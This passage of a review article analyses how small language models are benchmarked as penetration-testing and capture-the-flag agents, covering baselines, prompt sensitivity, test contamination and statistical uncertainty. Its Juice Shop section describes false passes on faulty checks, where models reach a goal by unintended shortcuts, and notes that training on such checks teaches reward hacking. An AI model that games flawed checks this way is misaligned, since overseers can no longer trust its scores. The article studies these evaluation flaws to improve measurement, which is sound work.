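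Ten runs per machine would not be enough to detect a small gain. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues of coding agents on 500 tasks, in which detecting a two-point gain took about nine runs per task and detecting a one-point gain took about 36. With only 12 machines, a difference of a few points between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

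### Size as a guide to the baseline

Normann and colleagues also tested other models without training them. The intervals below again assume independent runs.

| Untuned model | Success within 20 rounds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 40.8% | 32% to 50% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | 44% to 61% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 80.8% | 73% to 87% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 97% to 100% |

All three larger models scored higher than Qwen3 4B, but the scores didn't rise steadily with size. DeepSeek V3.2 is far too large for one graphics card, yet it scored 28 points lower than the much smaller Gemma 4 31B. DeepSeek solved only one machine in all ten runs and failed completely on three.

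Untrained Qwen3 4B also looks much stronger than the older small models in the previous section, which solved at most two of the 12 machines (17%) without hints. The scoring methods differ, but the gap remains after conversion. If a model succeeds in 40.8% of single runs, the share of machines it beats at least once in three runs must be between 41% and 79%. The low end applies if each machine always ends the same way, and the high end if every machine is equally hard. Both the model and the harness were newer, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

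For a team that wants the best result, the row for Gemma 4 31B matters most. Google's model is above both common size limits for a small model, but the researchers rounded its parameters to four bits so that it would fit on one consumer card with the memory of an RTX 5090. PrivEsc-LLM 4B beats untrained Gemma by 12.5 points, less than a quarter of its gain over untrained Qwen3 4B. Gemma also solved the twelfth machine in all ten runs.

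The financial argument for training also depends on which model is the alternative. The two final training runs cost $120.80 in rented computing time, not counting the experiments that led to them. Normann and colleagues calculate that this pays for itself after about 700 successful attacks if the alternative is Claude Opus 4.7, at 17.6 cents per success. PrivEsc-LLM 4B costs 0.2 cents per success and Gemma 5.5 times as much, or about 1.2 cents. Against Gemma, the training would take roughly 12,600 successes to pay for itself. Very few security teams would reach that number, although the smaller model would still be faster and need less memory.

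### The same model under three prompts

After the main test, the team checked how far the results depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a task. It had fixed three versions before running them:

- The detailed prompt, used everywhere else in the study, describes how to proceed.
- The budget prompt adds a request to be efficient and a short checklist for reasoning before each tool call.
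- The minimal prompt gives only the task, the limits on access and the condition for success.

The tools, the user's instruction and all the other settings stayed the same. Each model had 240 runs per prompt.

| Prompt | Untrained Qwen3 4B | After supervised fine-tuning | PrivEsc-LLM 4B | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 42.1% | 80.8% | 90.0% | 47.9 points |
| Budget | 25.4% | 76.2% | 91.7% | 66.3 points |
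| Minimal | 21.7% | 75.8% | 88.3% | 66.6 points |

Switching from the detailed prompt to the minimal one halved the untrained model's score but changed the final model's score by only 3.3 points. The gain from training therefore depends on the prompt almost entirely because the untrained model's score does. Training multiplied the score by 2.1 with the detailed prompt and by 4.1 with the minimal one.

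The published baseline used the prompt that worked best for the untrained model, which makes the comparison fairer. If the team had reported only the minimal prompt, the gain would have looked almost 19 points larger, though every number in the paper would still have been accurate. The gain is 46 points even between the untrained model under its best prompt and the trained model under its worst.

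Repeating the test with the detailed prompt also gives an idea of how much scores vary when the setup stays the same. The untrained model went from 40.8% to 42.1% and the trained model from 93.3% to 90.0%, so the measured gain from training fell from 52.5 points to 47.9.

Using the same prompt for every model keeps the conditions equal, but it can still put one of them at a disadvantage. The budget prompt lowered untrained Qwen3 4B's score by almost 17 points but gave Gemma 4 31B its best score, 82.5%. Gemma scored 80.4% with the detailed prompt and 77.1% with the minimal one.

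More rounds made up for some of the missing instructions. With 60 rounds, the untrained model reached 47.5%, 35.0% and 31.2% under the detailed, budget and minimal prompts. The gap between its best and worst prompts shrank from 20.4 points to 16.2.

The trained model presumably depends less on the prompt because training put the procedure into its parameters. The untrained model seems to know many of the same steps but needs the detailed prompt to use them. Part of the measured gain therefore comes from needing less prompting, which helps users who write their own short instructions much more than teams that already have a good prompt.

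Testing three prompts doesn't establish the best score the untrained model could reach. Normann and colleagues leave a full search for each model's best prompt to later work. They also didn't add the memory and analysis steps that Probst and colleagues built into their harness. Without hints, those steps raised the older small models' scores by about eight points. If the steps helped Qwen3 4B as much, the remaining gain from training would still be around 40 points.

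### Generated machines and excluded values

The 12-machine test has been public since 2023, along with its passwords and file names. A model trained on the test machines could memorise them. Normann and colleagues instead wrote ten generators, programs that build a new practice machine each time from random choices. Each generator covers one family of weakness, such as a leaked password, a password that several accounts share, or a badly protected scheduled job.

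They then matched each test machine to its closest generator and removed the test's own details from the random choices:

| Part of the test machine | What the team excluded from training |
|---|---|
| Weak or leaked password | That password, and its pairing with the administrator account |
| File that contains a password | The file's name |
| Program with too many rights | That program, including close variants |
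| Scheduled job | The job's name, and the names of its script or folders |
| Ordinary user account | The account's name and home folder |

Learning to try one particular password would not help a model in the test, because it has to find the password that the test machine uses. Keeping the excluded details out of the practice machines from the start is stricter than searching finished training text for matching phrases. For the machines without a matching generator, the team searched the finished recordings for telltale fragments of the solution and found none.

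The team also used a separate set of generated machines to choose the prompt, the reward, the training settings and the version of the model to keep. It ran the 12 test machines only after making these choices. This avoids a common source of inflated gains, because a team that tries many versions and keeps the one with the best test score is partly selecting for luck.

On those separate generated machines, the model scored 73.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 90.0% after reinforcement learning, close to its test scores of 79.2% and 93.3%. The two sets differ in difficulty, but the similar scores suggest that the result is not specific to the 12 test machines.

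These controls cover only the fine-tuning. Qwen3 4B's original training may have included the published test, which would have raised the baseline. The controls also don't keep the test's kinds of weakness out of the fine-tuning. Ten of the 12 test machines belong to a family with its own generator, so on those machines the test measures whether the model can handle a new example of a familiar problem.

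### The weakness left out of training

The team withheld one family of problems from training to see how the model would handle an unfamiliar one. On the test machine from this family, the user has too much control over Docker, a system for running containers, and can use this to take over the whole machine. No generator produced a machine of this kind. The trained model succeeded in two of ten runs within 20 rounds and three of ten within 60.

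| Relation of the test machine to the training | Machines | Successful runs of PrivEsc-LLM 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Family has its own generator | 10 | 100 of 100 |
| No direct counterpart, but a similar family in training | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| Family withheld completely | 1 | 2 of 10 |

The headline score depends on this mixture. If half of the machines had been like the withheld one and the success rates had stayed the same, the trained model would have scored 60%.

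On the machine without a direct counterpart, the user may run any program as administrator without a password. One generator gave the user this right for a single program, so the perfect score on this machine shows only that the skill transfers to a closely related setup.

In all of the failed container runs, the model recognised that the user's control over containers was the way in. In most of them, it gained administrator rights inside a container it had started and mistook this for success, although it did not yet control the machine running the container.

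Normann and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which largely strengthens what a model can already do. Results on the two machines where the supervised version was inconsistent fit this account. It succeeded in five of ten runs on the machine with a weak administrator password and in four of ten on one with an insecure scheduled job. After reinforcement learning, the model succeeded in all ten runs on both. On the container machine, successes rose from zero to two, which could easily be luck.

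Most of the gain came from supervised fine-tuning, where it is less clear that training sharpened an existing skill. A small model trained on recordings of a stronger one can learn steps that it would never have found alone. Going from zero successes to ten on a machine would suggest a new skill, while going from four to ten would suggest that the model had become more reliable at something it could already do. The average of 40.8% doesn't show which happened, because a model could reach it with a moderate success rate on every machine or with perfect scores on a few. The sensitivity to prompts is evidence for sharpening, since a model that loses half its score with a shorter prompt must already have had much of the ability.

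Ten runs on one withheld family are weak evidence in either direction. The 95% interval for two successes in ten is 6% to 51%, which includes the untrained model's average of 40.8%. The container machine may also be hard for a model of this size regardless of training, although Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 4.7 each beat it all ten times. Normann and colleagues suspect a limit in the 4B model itself.

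A more informative experiment would train ten models, each without one of the ten generator families, and compare each with the untrained model on the family withheld from it. Training all ten would cost about $1,200 in computing time at the price of the original training. If each model still improved on its withheld family, the training would have taught something general about attacking Linux machines. A team could expect little help with weaknesses for which it had written no generator if each model improved only on the nine families it was trained on.

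## One untuned model with two very different penetration-testing baselines

Changing the prompt moved untrained Qwen3 4B's score on the Linux machines by about 20 points. Scores can differ much more when two groups test the same model on different tasks. Qwen3-32B, a model from Alibaba, completed 30.3% of the tasks in one penetration-testing benchmark and passed 85.4% of its attempts in another test, both times without further training. Like Gemma 4 31B, it exceeds both common size limits for a small model but fits on some consumer graphics cards at four bits per parameter.

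The lower score is the baseline for xOffense, a 2025 penetration-testing system from researchers funded by Vietnam National University Ho Chi Minh City. Their fine-tuned version of the model scored 72.7%. The higher score comes from McGrath (2026) at the security company TrustedSec, who tested six models on a practice web shop for *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*. McGrath included Qwen3-32B because xOffense was built on it.

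### The AutoPenBench tasks

The xOffense team used *AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024), a set of 33 penetration-testing tasks. Each task uses containers that hold a vulnerable system and a workstation with standard security tools. The agent can run any command on the workstation. To succeed, it has to break into the system, find a flag and submit it.

Of the 33 tasks, 22 resemble exercises from cybersecurity courses and cover access control, websites, networks and cryptography. The other 11 use real flaws published between 2014 and 2024, all with a severity score of at least 7.5 out of 10. Metasploit, a public attack toolkit, has a ready-made attack for each. The reference solutions take 3 to 19 commands.

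Gioacchini and colleagues' own agent, which ran on GPT-4o, solved seven tasks (21%), only one of which involved a real-world vulnerability. On the tasks it failed, it completed about 40% of the intermediate steps on average. When a person split the work into smaller steps and guided the agent through them, it solved 21 tasks.

### From 10 tasks to 24

xOffense divides a penetration test into three phases: gathering information, scanning for weaknesses and attacking. A planning component keeps a list of tasks and revises it after failures, and a summary carries the findings from one phase to the next. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-32B with LoRA, one of the methods Huang used on Llama 3.

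| Kind of task | Tasks | Solved by untuned Qwen3-32B | Solved by fine-tuned Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Websites | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Networks | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Real published flaws | 11 | 3 | 6 |
| All | 33 | 10 (30.3%) | 24 (72.7%) |

The Wilson intervals are 17% to 47% before fine-tuning and 56% to 85% after. They don't overlap, but a standard interval for the difference between the two scores runs from 18 to 60 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

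Both models tried the same tasks, so the number of tasks that changed from failure to success also matters. The paper gives only totals, but the totals for each kind of task show that at most six tasks can have gone from solved to unsolved. If six did, 20 went the other way. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about once in 100 times, so the fine-tuned system was almost certainly better on these tasks.

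Fine-tuning may not have caused the whole 42-point gain. The paper labels the untuned Qwen3-32B "Base", which could mean that the model worked alone or within the xOffense multi-agent system. In the paper's results for intermediate steps, a Llama model with this label worked alone. If the label means the same for Qwen3-32B, the gain also includes the effect of the xOffense system.

That effect could be large. *VulnBot* (Kong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system with the same three phases and a similar planner. Without further training, Llama 3.1 405B solved three AutoPenBench tasks alone and ten inside VulnBot. The xOffense paper attributes Qwen3-32B's gain to fine-tuning, but its discussion of the intermediate steps also credits the system's retrieval of stored knowledge. Running the untuned and fine-tuned models in the same system, with the same stored knowledge, would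 separate these effects.

### Runs behind the scores

xOffense ran its tests five times, but its formula for the overall score divides the number of machines compromised by the total number of machines. It doesn't define how to count a machine that a model compromises in only some of the runs.

In the VulnBot paper, Kong and colleagues report 19 successes and 146 failures for their best model. That makes 165 attempts, or five for each of the 33 tasks, and a success rate of 11.5% per attempt. Their overall score for the same model is 30.3%, or ten tasks, so they must have counted a task as solved if any of the five attempts succeeded. The xOffense paper prints this score next to its own and probably used the same rule. If so, untuned Qwen3-32B's ten solved tasks could represent anywhere from 10 to 50 successes in 165 attempts, or 6% to 30%.

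The results for intermediate steps show how much the rule matters, because the paper reports them in both ways:

| Intermediate steps completed | Untuned | Fine-tuned | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least once in five runs | 166 of 317 (52%) | 251 of 317 (79%) | 27 |
| Average of the five runs | 73 of 317 (23%) | 193 of 317 (61%) | 38 |

The untuned model completed many steps in one run and missed them in the next. Counting the best of five runs hides this inconsistency. It raises the baseline more than the fine-tuned score, so the gain from fine-tuning looks smaller. A team that plans to run its agent once per target should use the second row.

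### Competitors' scores from earlier papers

The paper also compares xOffense with GPT-4o, VulnBot and PentestGPT. The VulnBot and PentestGPT figures exactly match those in the tables of Kong and colleagues, who took their GPT-4o figures from the AutoPenBench paper. The only new scores in the xOffense comparison are therefore the two for Qwen3-32B.

The older scores were measured under different conditions. GPT-4o had 30 steps for the course-style tasks and 60 for those based on real vulnerabilities, and its success rates are consistent with a single run per task. VulnBot had 15 steps and five runs. Three AutoPenBench reference solutions take more than 15 commands, so an agent limited to 15 steps has to find a shorter route or put several commands into one step.

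The number of intermediate steps doesn't match either. Kong and colleagues counted 210 steps across the 33 tasks, the xOffense team counted 317, and the command lists in the original AutoPenBench paper add up to 243. The xOffense paper reports that its model beat VulnBot by 10 points on intermediate steps, but that compares 251 of 317 steps with 145 of 210. The before-and-after comparison avoids this problem because both Qwen scores use the same 317 steps.

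### Training on walkthroughs

The xOffense team collected walkthroughs of more than 1,000 practice machines from the websites TryHackMe, Hack The Box and VulnHub, and rewrote them as questions and answers with step-by-step reasoning. They also added public security datasets, including one from the makers of WhiteRabbitNeo, the security model used in the Linux tests.

Some of this material probably overlaps with AutoPenBench. The 11 real flaws include Heartbleed and Log4Shell, two of the best known of the past 15 years, so the walkthroughs are likely to cover several of them. But the gain was smaller on the real flaws (from 3 to 6 of 11) than on the course-style tasks (from 7 to 18 of 22), so memorised attacks on famous flaws can't explain most of the improvement. The course-style tasks, however, resemble the beginners' machines on the three websites.

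The risk is greater for the team's second benchmark. All 13 of its machines come from VulnHub, which is also a source of the training data, so that data could include walkthroughs of the test machines. The paper doesn't mention removing such walkthroughs when it describes the data, although its limitations section acknowledges that dataset artefacts may explain part of the improvement.

xOffense also stores successful steps in a searchable memory, so that it can look them up when a later step fails. Gioacchini and colleagues had criticised another system for keeping a memory across tasks, because one task can then affect the result of the next. If xOffense's memory carried over between runs, a success in the first run could have helped the next four. This would not affect a best-of-five score on the same task, which is already counted as solved, but it could help with other tasks and would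 raise the average over five runs.

### The Juice Shop test

McGrath's test used a single target, Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web shop for security training. The final version had eight tasks, two of each kind:

- bypassing the login form through the database behind it
- forging or misusing the tokens that identify a logged-in user
- reading files that the shop should not hand out
- exploiting weak checks on what a user may do, such as opening another customer's basket

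Each model had 100 attempts at each task, 800 in total, with 5 or 10 turns per attempt. It had one tool for sending web requests and one for converting text between formats, but no planner, memory or summary. If a model replied in plain text, the harness sent a message instructing it to use the tool. Some prompts gave only an address and a goal, while others included step-by-step instructions.

| Untuned model | Parameters | Attempts passed | Average time per attempt |
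|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 788 of 800 (98.5%) | 68 seconds |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27B | 780 (97.5%) | 92 seconds |
| Devstral Small 2 | 24B | 765 (95.6%) | 23 seconds |
| Nemotron 3 Super | about 87B | 736 (92.0%) | 50 seconds |
| Qwen3-Coder | 30B | 692 (86.5%) | 19 seconds |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 683 (85.4%) | 259 seconds |

Qwen3-32B came last and was the slowest. Of its 117 failures, 110 came from three tasks: the two login tasks, where it passed 70% and 62% of attempts, and one file task, where it passed 58%. It passed 493 of 500 attempts on the other five tasks. In the harder login task, the form rejected the first attempt because of the input's format, and Qwen3-32B often repeated the same failed request until it ran out of turns.

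The 95% interval for 683 of 800 is 83% to 88%, but as with the 12 Linux machines, it applies only to these tasks. The model passed 58 of 100 identical attempts, so its outputs are not deterministic at the chosen temperature of 0.3, although McGrath describes them that way.

Before the test, McGrath asked each model about the flaws in Juice Shop. All six responses showed prior knowledge of the application, and most described specific weaknesses in it. The models' baselines therefore partly reflect memorized information about the target, which public guides describe in detail.

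### Impossible tasks and false passes

McGrath had planned 30 tasks of nine kinds and reports in detail why only eight were left. Lack of time was the main reason, but several tasks turned out to be faulty:

| Removed task | Score | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading a malicious document | 0 of 100 | The request tool couldn't send files in the form the shop required |
| Reading a protected system file | 0 of 136 | The shop's flaw doesn't give access to that file |
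| Forging a signed login token | 85% for Nemotron | No tool could sign a token, and the passing attempts used other methods |
| Planting a script through the search box | 11% for Qwen3.5 27B | An error page repeated part of the model's input, and the check mistook this for success |
| Planting a script through order tracking | 95% for Qwen3.5 27B | The check looked for the script's text and couldn't tell whether the script ran |

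The first two faults would make a baseline too low. McGrath found that the models wrote correct malicious documents, but the tool couldn't deliver them. Fine-tuning can't raise the score on such a task, so including one only shrinks the measured gain.

The other three faults make a baseline too high. The check for the signed-token task looked for certain email addresses in the shop's reply. Nemotron got them by logging in as an administrator through a different flaw, or by a simpler forgery from another task. McGrath decoded the tokens from every passing attempt and found that no model had used the intended attack in any of 681 attempts. False passes are also dangerous in training, because a model rewarded through such a check would learn the shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking.

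One of the final eight tasks has the same fault. Its prompt asks the model to crack a weak secret behind the login tokens, but Juice Shop has no such secret. The models passed 98.5% of attempts, nearly always by logging in as an administrator and reusing the token they received. McGrath kept the task as a test of chaining tool calls and warns that the score doesn't measure token cracking.

McGrath had first solved every task by hand, which should have exposed this fault. But the manual solution to the token task used a short program to sign the token, and the models had no tool for signing. Such a check works only if the person uses exactly the tools the model will have.

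Three other tasks, which required extracting data from the shop's database over many requests, looked valid but were too hard. Qwen3.5 27B, the second-best model in the final table, failed all 256 attempts, and McGrath removed the tasks. McGrath suspects that the harness contributed to the failures because it had no memory. Removing these tasks makes the baseline look much better, but it also excludes the ones where fine-tuning would have had the most room to help.

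These decisions change Qwen3-32B's baseline considerably:

| Way of counting | Qwen3-32B's score |
|---|---|
| Eight tasks, as published | 85% |
| Without the faulty token task | 83% to 84% |
| With every pass on the token task counted as a failure | 73% to 74% |
| Eight tasks plus the three extraction tasks, if it failed all of those | 62% |

The last row is an assumption, since McGrath reports no extraction results for Qwen3-32B. By the same calculation, Qwen3.5 27B falls from 97.5% to 71%.

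### Comparing the two baselines

The two published scores also use different rules. If the xOffense paper counted the best of five attempts, the fair equivalent for Juice Shop is the chance that Qwen3-32B solves a task at least once in five tries. That chance is 1 − 0.42⁵, or 98.7%, on its worst task, which has a 58% pass rate, and would average above 99% over the eight tasks. Scored the same way, the two tests would differ by about 70 points, more than the published 55.

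Most of this difference comes from the tasks. AutoPenBench has 33 targets, and in many of them the agent has to discover the system, get in, raise its privileges and find a flag. A failure at any stage scores zero. The Juice Shop prompts give the address of the page to attack, and several tasks need only one or two requests. Devstral solved most of its tasks on the first tool call. The eight tasks also exclude those McGrath found impossible or far too hard.

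The choice of test therefore limits the gain that fine-tuning can show. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B could gain at most 14.6 points on Juice Shop, nearly all of them on three tasks, but almost 70 on AutoPenBench. A team that trains a model for multi-stage attacks would learn little from Juice Shop, but the test would be enough for a team that wants a quick check of whether a web page has a known type of flaw.

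Newer models also make Qwen3-32B a weaker baseline. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B are smaller, yet their pass rates without fine-tuning were at least 12 percentage points higher. They may already have closed part of the gap between the fine-tuned model and an untuned one, but nobody has published their scores in the xOffense system.

### The missing small models

The Juice Shop table contains no model below 24B. McGrath started with 21 models and removed three smaller ones, Granite 4 3B, Phi-4 14B and GPT-OSS-20b, because they failed to produce reliable tool calls. McGrath removed others for unrelated reasons, such as being a second model from the same family.

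Removing the three smaller models was a sensible way to save a week of computing time, but it distorts the record of small-model baselines. The lowest score in the table is 85.4%, which makes models that run on a team's own hardware look dependable. Only seven of the 4,800 attempts ended in a technical error such as malformed output, partly because McGrath had already removed the models most likely to produce such errors. The six remaining models averaged 92.6%. If the three smaller models had stayed in and failed every attempt, the average across all nine would have been 61.7%. Their real scores were probably somewhat above zero, but the account doesn't include them.

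Teams short of memory or money would be most likely to fine-tune the models that have no published baseline. Suppose a team trains Granite 4 3B on security tasks and the model then passes half of the Juice Shop attempts. The team might compare this result with Qwen3-32B's 85% and conclude that the training failed. If it assumed a baseline of zero, it would credit security training with a gain that may come mostly from learning to call a tool, as probably happened with Cisco's Antares models.

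Trouble with tool calls doesn't show that a model lacks security knowledge. Phi-4 had scored 91% on CyberMetric's multiple-choice questions, and GPT-OSS-20b had recognised the FreeBSD overflow in Fort's test. McGrath found that even Qwen3-Coder, one of the models that stayed in, could describe how to open another customer's basket but often kept requesting its own. eSecurity Planet's *BSides 2026*, a report on a conference talk, describes another study in which models named the right flaw and then sent malformed requests or attacked the wrong machine. According to that study, current scores can't distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one whose ability wasn't drawn out.

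Small models also do not always make unreliable tool calls. In *MANTRA* (2026), a test of whether agents follow written procedures outside security, an 8B Qwen3 model crashed in only 1.8% of attempts, and most of its failures were wrong actions. The abstract of *Let it hack*, from the University of Portsmouth, reports that 14B and 32B Qwen models carried out several real attacks on a standard test system without human help. A 14B model can therefore work as an attacking agent in a suitable harness, although the abstract gives no success rate to compare with those here.

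Large models have the same trouble when the format doesn't suit them. *AIRTBench* (2025), a test of attacks on AI systems, required models to write tool calls between XML tags, a strict kind of text markup. OpenAI's GPT models made syntax errors in about 3% of calls, while some versions of Google's Gemini made them in more than half. Trying to recover from the errors also used up space in the models' working memory. In the joint government study *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, one of the two open models called a nonexistent tool in 33% of its attempts, and the other did so in 2%.

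McGrath deliberately kept the tool descriptions short, with no examples or explanation of what a tool returns, and therefore calls the published pass rates a lower bound. Fuller descriptions might have let some of the three dropped models take part. McGrath didn't test this, so it's unclear whether the models or the descriptions were the problem.

An evaluator can keep such models in the table by reporting the share of valid tool calls next to the pass rate, as Cersosimo did with valid quiz answers. Giving partial credit for intermediate steps also helps. Gioacchini and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini five times on AutoPenBench's simplest access-control task. It completed 55% of the intermediate steps but failed every time because it couldn't keep to the required output format. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in two of its five runs but completed only 12% of the steps in the other three.

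Models that make valid tool calls can still fail in different ways. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) sorted the errors of 19 models on 1,000 tasks, some of them in security, by whether the model skipped a tool it needed, ignored the result, invented a result or used a tool it didn't need. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B are almost the same size, but their accuracy differed by 89 points on tasks that needed no tool, because the Llama model nearly always called one anyway. Training would have to correct a different fault in each model, and a pass rate alone would not identify that fault.

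## Capture-the-flag challenges whose solutions are public

The training data for xOffense may have included walkthroughs of its own test machines. Contest challenges carry the same risk on a larger scale, because players publish their solutions, called write-ups, soon after a contest ends. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned 6,188 write-ups into training material for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. It reports that the 32B version's score on three contest benchmarks rose by 13.1 percentage points, from 20.3% to 33.4%, while the 14B version gained 10.5 points and the 8B version 9.0.

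### Three benchmarks and two training sets

All three benchmarks consist of old contest challenges:

| Benchmark | Source | Level | Challenges used |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | picoCTF, an educational contest site | High school | 91 of 100 |
| NYU CTF Bench | CSAW contests, 2017–2023 | University | 192 of 200 |
| Cybench | Four professional contests, 2022–2024 | Professional | 40 of 40 |

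The team left out 17 challenges that it couldn't set up. Each model ran at a temperature of zero and had a Linux terminal, one attempt per challenge and at most 40 turns.

Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, trained the three Qwen3 models on 486 recordings of larger models solving challenges in working containers. Their earlier project, Cyber-Zero, used 9,464 recordings in which one model played the contestant and another, which could see the write-up, simulated the computer.

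The table below converts the percentages in the CTF-Dojo paper into numbers of solved challenges.

| Model | Benchmark | Untuned | After Cyber-Zero training | After CTF-Dojo training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | InterCode-CTF (91) | 38 | 59 | 49 |
| 8B | NYU CTF Bench (192) | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 8B | Cybench (40) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 8B | All (323) | 43 (13.3%) | 75 (23.2%) | 61 (18.9%) |
| 14B | InterCode-CTF | 55 | 67 | 65 |
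| 14B | NYU CTF Bench | 5 | 19 | 11 |
| 14B | Cybench | 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 14B | All | 65 (20.1%) | 94 (29.1%) | 83 (25.7%) |
| 32B | InterCode-CTF | 60 | 75 | 76 |
| 32B | NYU CTF Bench | 9 | 26 | 20 |
| 32B | Cybench | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 32B | All | 71 (22.0%) | 108 (33.4%) | 103 (31.9%) |

The 8B model's overall gain is too large to be luck. The 95% confidence intervals for its solve rate are 10% to 17% before Cyber-Zero training and 19% to 28% after. But 21 of the 32 additional challenges it solved came from InterCode-CTF, the easiest benchmark.

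The untuned 8B model scored near zero on the two harder benchmarks. Its score on NYU CTF Bench quadrupled after fine-tuning, but only from three challenges to twelve. At most three challenges can have gone from solved to unsolved. In that case, twelve would have gone from unsolved to solved, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 28 times. Cybench has too few challenges to support strong conclusions about any one model. The untuned 32B model solved two of them, and the untuned 14B model solved five.

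### Several baselines for one model

The 13.1-point gain is probably measured from too low a baseline. In Cyber-Zero's main results, the untuned 14B and 32B models score 55.0% and 60.0% on InterCode-CTF. In the CTF-Dojo paper, the same models score 60.4% and 65.9%, or 55 and 60 of 91 challenges. The lower scores seem to come from dividing the same 55 and 60 by the original 100 challenges, whereas the tuned scores are consistent with dividing by 91.

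With 91 as the divisor throughout, the 32B model gained 11.4 points and the 14B model 9.0. Cyber-Zero also gives 11.4 points in its conclusion, but 13.1 in its abstract. Elsewhere, it gives the untuned 32B model 69.7% on InterCode-CTF and reports an average gain of 6.2 points. The paper therefore reports three different gains for the same model. The 11.4-point figure has the best support, because it agrees with the follow-up paper and with whole numbers of challenges.

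The 8B model's baseline on InterCode-CTF, by contrast, fell from 46.5% in the first paper to 41.8% in the second. The first figure doesn't match a whole number of solved challenges out of either 91 or 100. The 8B model gained 9.0 points over the first baseline and 9.9 over the second.

A broken starting model gained even more from Cyber-Zero training. SWE-agent-LM 7B, which other researchers had fine-tuned for software engineering, solved none of the 323 challenges before the training and about 17% afterwards, a gain of 16.7 points. Qwen2.5 7B, from the same model family, also reached about 17%, but it gained only 6.0 points because it started from 10.8%. Zhuo and colleagues found that SWE-agent-LM 7B failed at basic instruction-following, so much of its gain probably came from repairing that failure.

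### Removing the overlap

Cyber-Zero discarded every write-up from the competitions that supply the three benchmarks, to keep test challenges out of its training data. This also removed other challenges by the same organisers, which often share themes and tricks with the test challenges. But a filter by competition would miss a test challenge that another contest reused under a new name, or a write-up from another contest that explains an older test challenge for comparison. Such references are possible because the training write-ups run to 2025 and the test challenges end in 2024.

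CTF-Dojo started from a public archive of challenges and removed three that also appear in the benchmarks, which left 658. The larger models used write-ups as hints for some challenges when producing the training recordings. The researchers blacked out the flags in the hints, deleted the hints from the finished recordings and checked a fifth of the recordings by hand for traces of them.

These measures apply only to the fine-tuning data. Alibaba released Qwen3 in 2025, after all the test challenges and many of their write-ups had become public, so Qwen3's original training data may include some of the solutions.

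DeepSeek-V3, the model that generated the Cyber-Zero recordings, solved 12 of the 192 challenges on NYU CTF Bench by itself, while the 32B model trained on its recordings solved 26. The write-ups may have taught the smaller model techniques that DeepSeek-V3 did not use in its own attempts, as the project intended, but a leak of test solutions would produce the same pattern.

### How a leak changes the measured gain

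Suppose a test has 100 challenges, 30 of which have solutions online. A model solves 10% of the challenges whose solutions it has never seen. If it has seen the solution, it solves half, whatever its skill. Useful training raises the first rate from 10% to 20%, and useless training leaves it at 10%. The measured gain then depends on where the 30 solutions turn up:

| Where the 30 solutions appear | Fine-tuning | Score before | Score after | Measured gain |
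|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere in the training data | Useful | 10 | 20 | 10 points |
| In the original training data | Useful | 22 | 29 | 7 points |
| In the fine-tuning data | Useful | 10 | 29 | 19 points |
| In the fine-tuning data | Useless | 10 | 22 | 12 points |

In the second row, the baseline model solves 7 challenges through skill and 15 from memory. Training doubles the 7 but doesn't change the 15, so the measured gain includes only part of the real improvement. In the last row, the model has learned only the answers to 30 test challenges, yet it gains more than the model in the first row, whose training was useful.

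Let k be the share of test challenges with leaked solutions, Δm the gain on those challenges and Δu the gain on the others. The measured gain is

(1 − k)Δu + kΔm

For the last row this gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 40 = 12 points. Reporting Δu and Δm separately would show that the whole gain came from the 30 leaked challenges. To separate them, the evaluator needs to know which solutions are public, and for contest challenges a web search is usually enough to find out.

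The CTF-Dojo paper provides a rough estimate of how much a solution helps a small model. Untuned Qwen3 14B solved 12.9% of the 658 training challenges without hints and 21.1% when the prompt included a write-up, where one existed, a gain of about 54 challenges. Only 150 challenges had a matching write-up. If all the additional successes came from those 150, write-ups raised the success rate on them by about 36 percentage points. A solution that appeared once in a model's original training data would probably help less than one in the prompt.

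### Asking for the flag

The simplest test for leaked answers is to ask the model for the flag without giving it any files or tools. *Reveree* (2026), a study of how agents analyse compiled programs, describes such a test. The models saw only the description of a challenge, so an exact answer almost has to come from memory.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 7.4% of the picoCTF flags exactly, which is consistent with two of the 27 challenges of this type in InterCode-CTF. On 25.9% of the flags, its answer was a partial match, sharing at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. Two OpenAI models had partial matches on 25.9% and 18.5% but no exact ones. On NYU CTF Bench, no model reproduced a flag, and at most 3.3% of answers were partial matches.

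The partial matches are weak evidence of memorization, since flags often contain words that a model could guess from the title or description. The exact matches are hard to explain unless the models had memorized the flags. They come from the same source as InterCode-CTF, the benchmark that accounted for most of the 8B model's gain. The models in this test are far larger than Qwen3 8B, which may recall less because small models can store less text.

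A team can run this check on its own model before and after fine-tuning with almost no effort. A rise in recall would suggest a leak in the fine-tuning data. A lack of recall is less informative, because a model that cannot reproduce the flag may still have memorized how to solve the challenge.

### Challenges with and without official solutions

*AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes 150 cryptography challenges from contests, most of them from 2023 or later, and splits them by whether their solutions are public. The organisers had published official solutions to 85 of them, and the other 65 had none online. Seventeen models had three attempts at each challenge, with up to 100 turns per attempt.

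| Model | Solved, official solution online (85) | Solved, no official solution (65) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40 (47%) | 44 (68%) |
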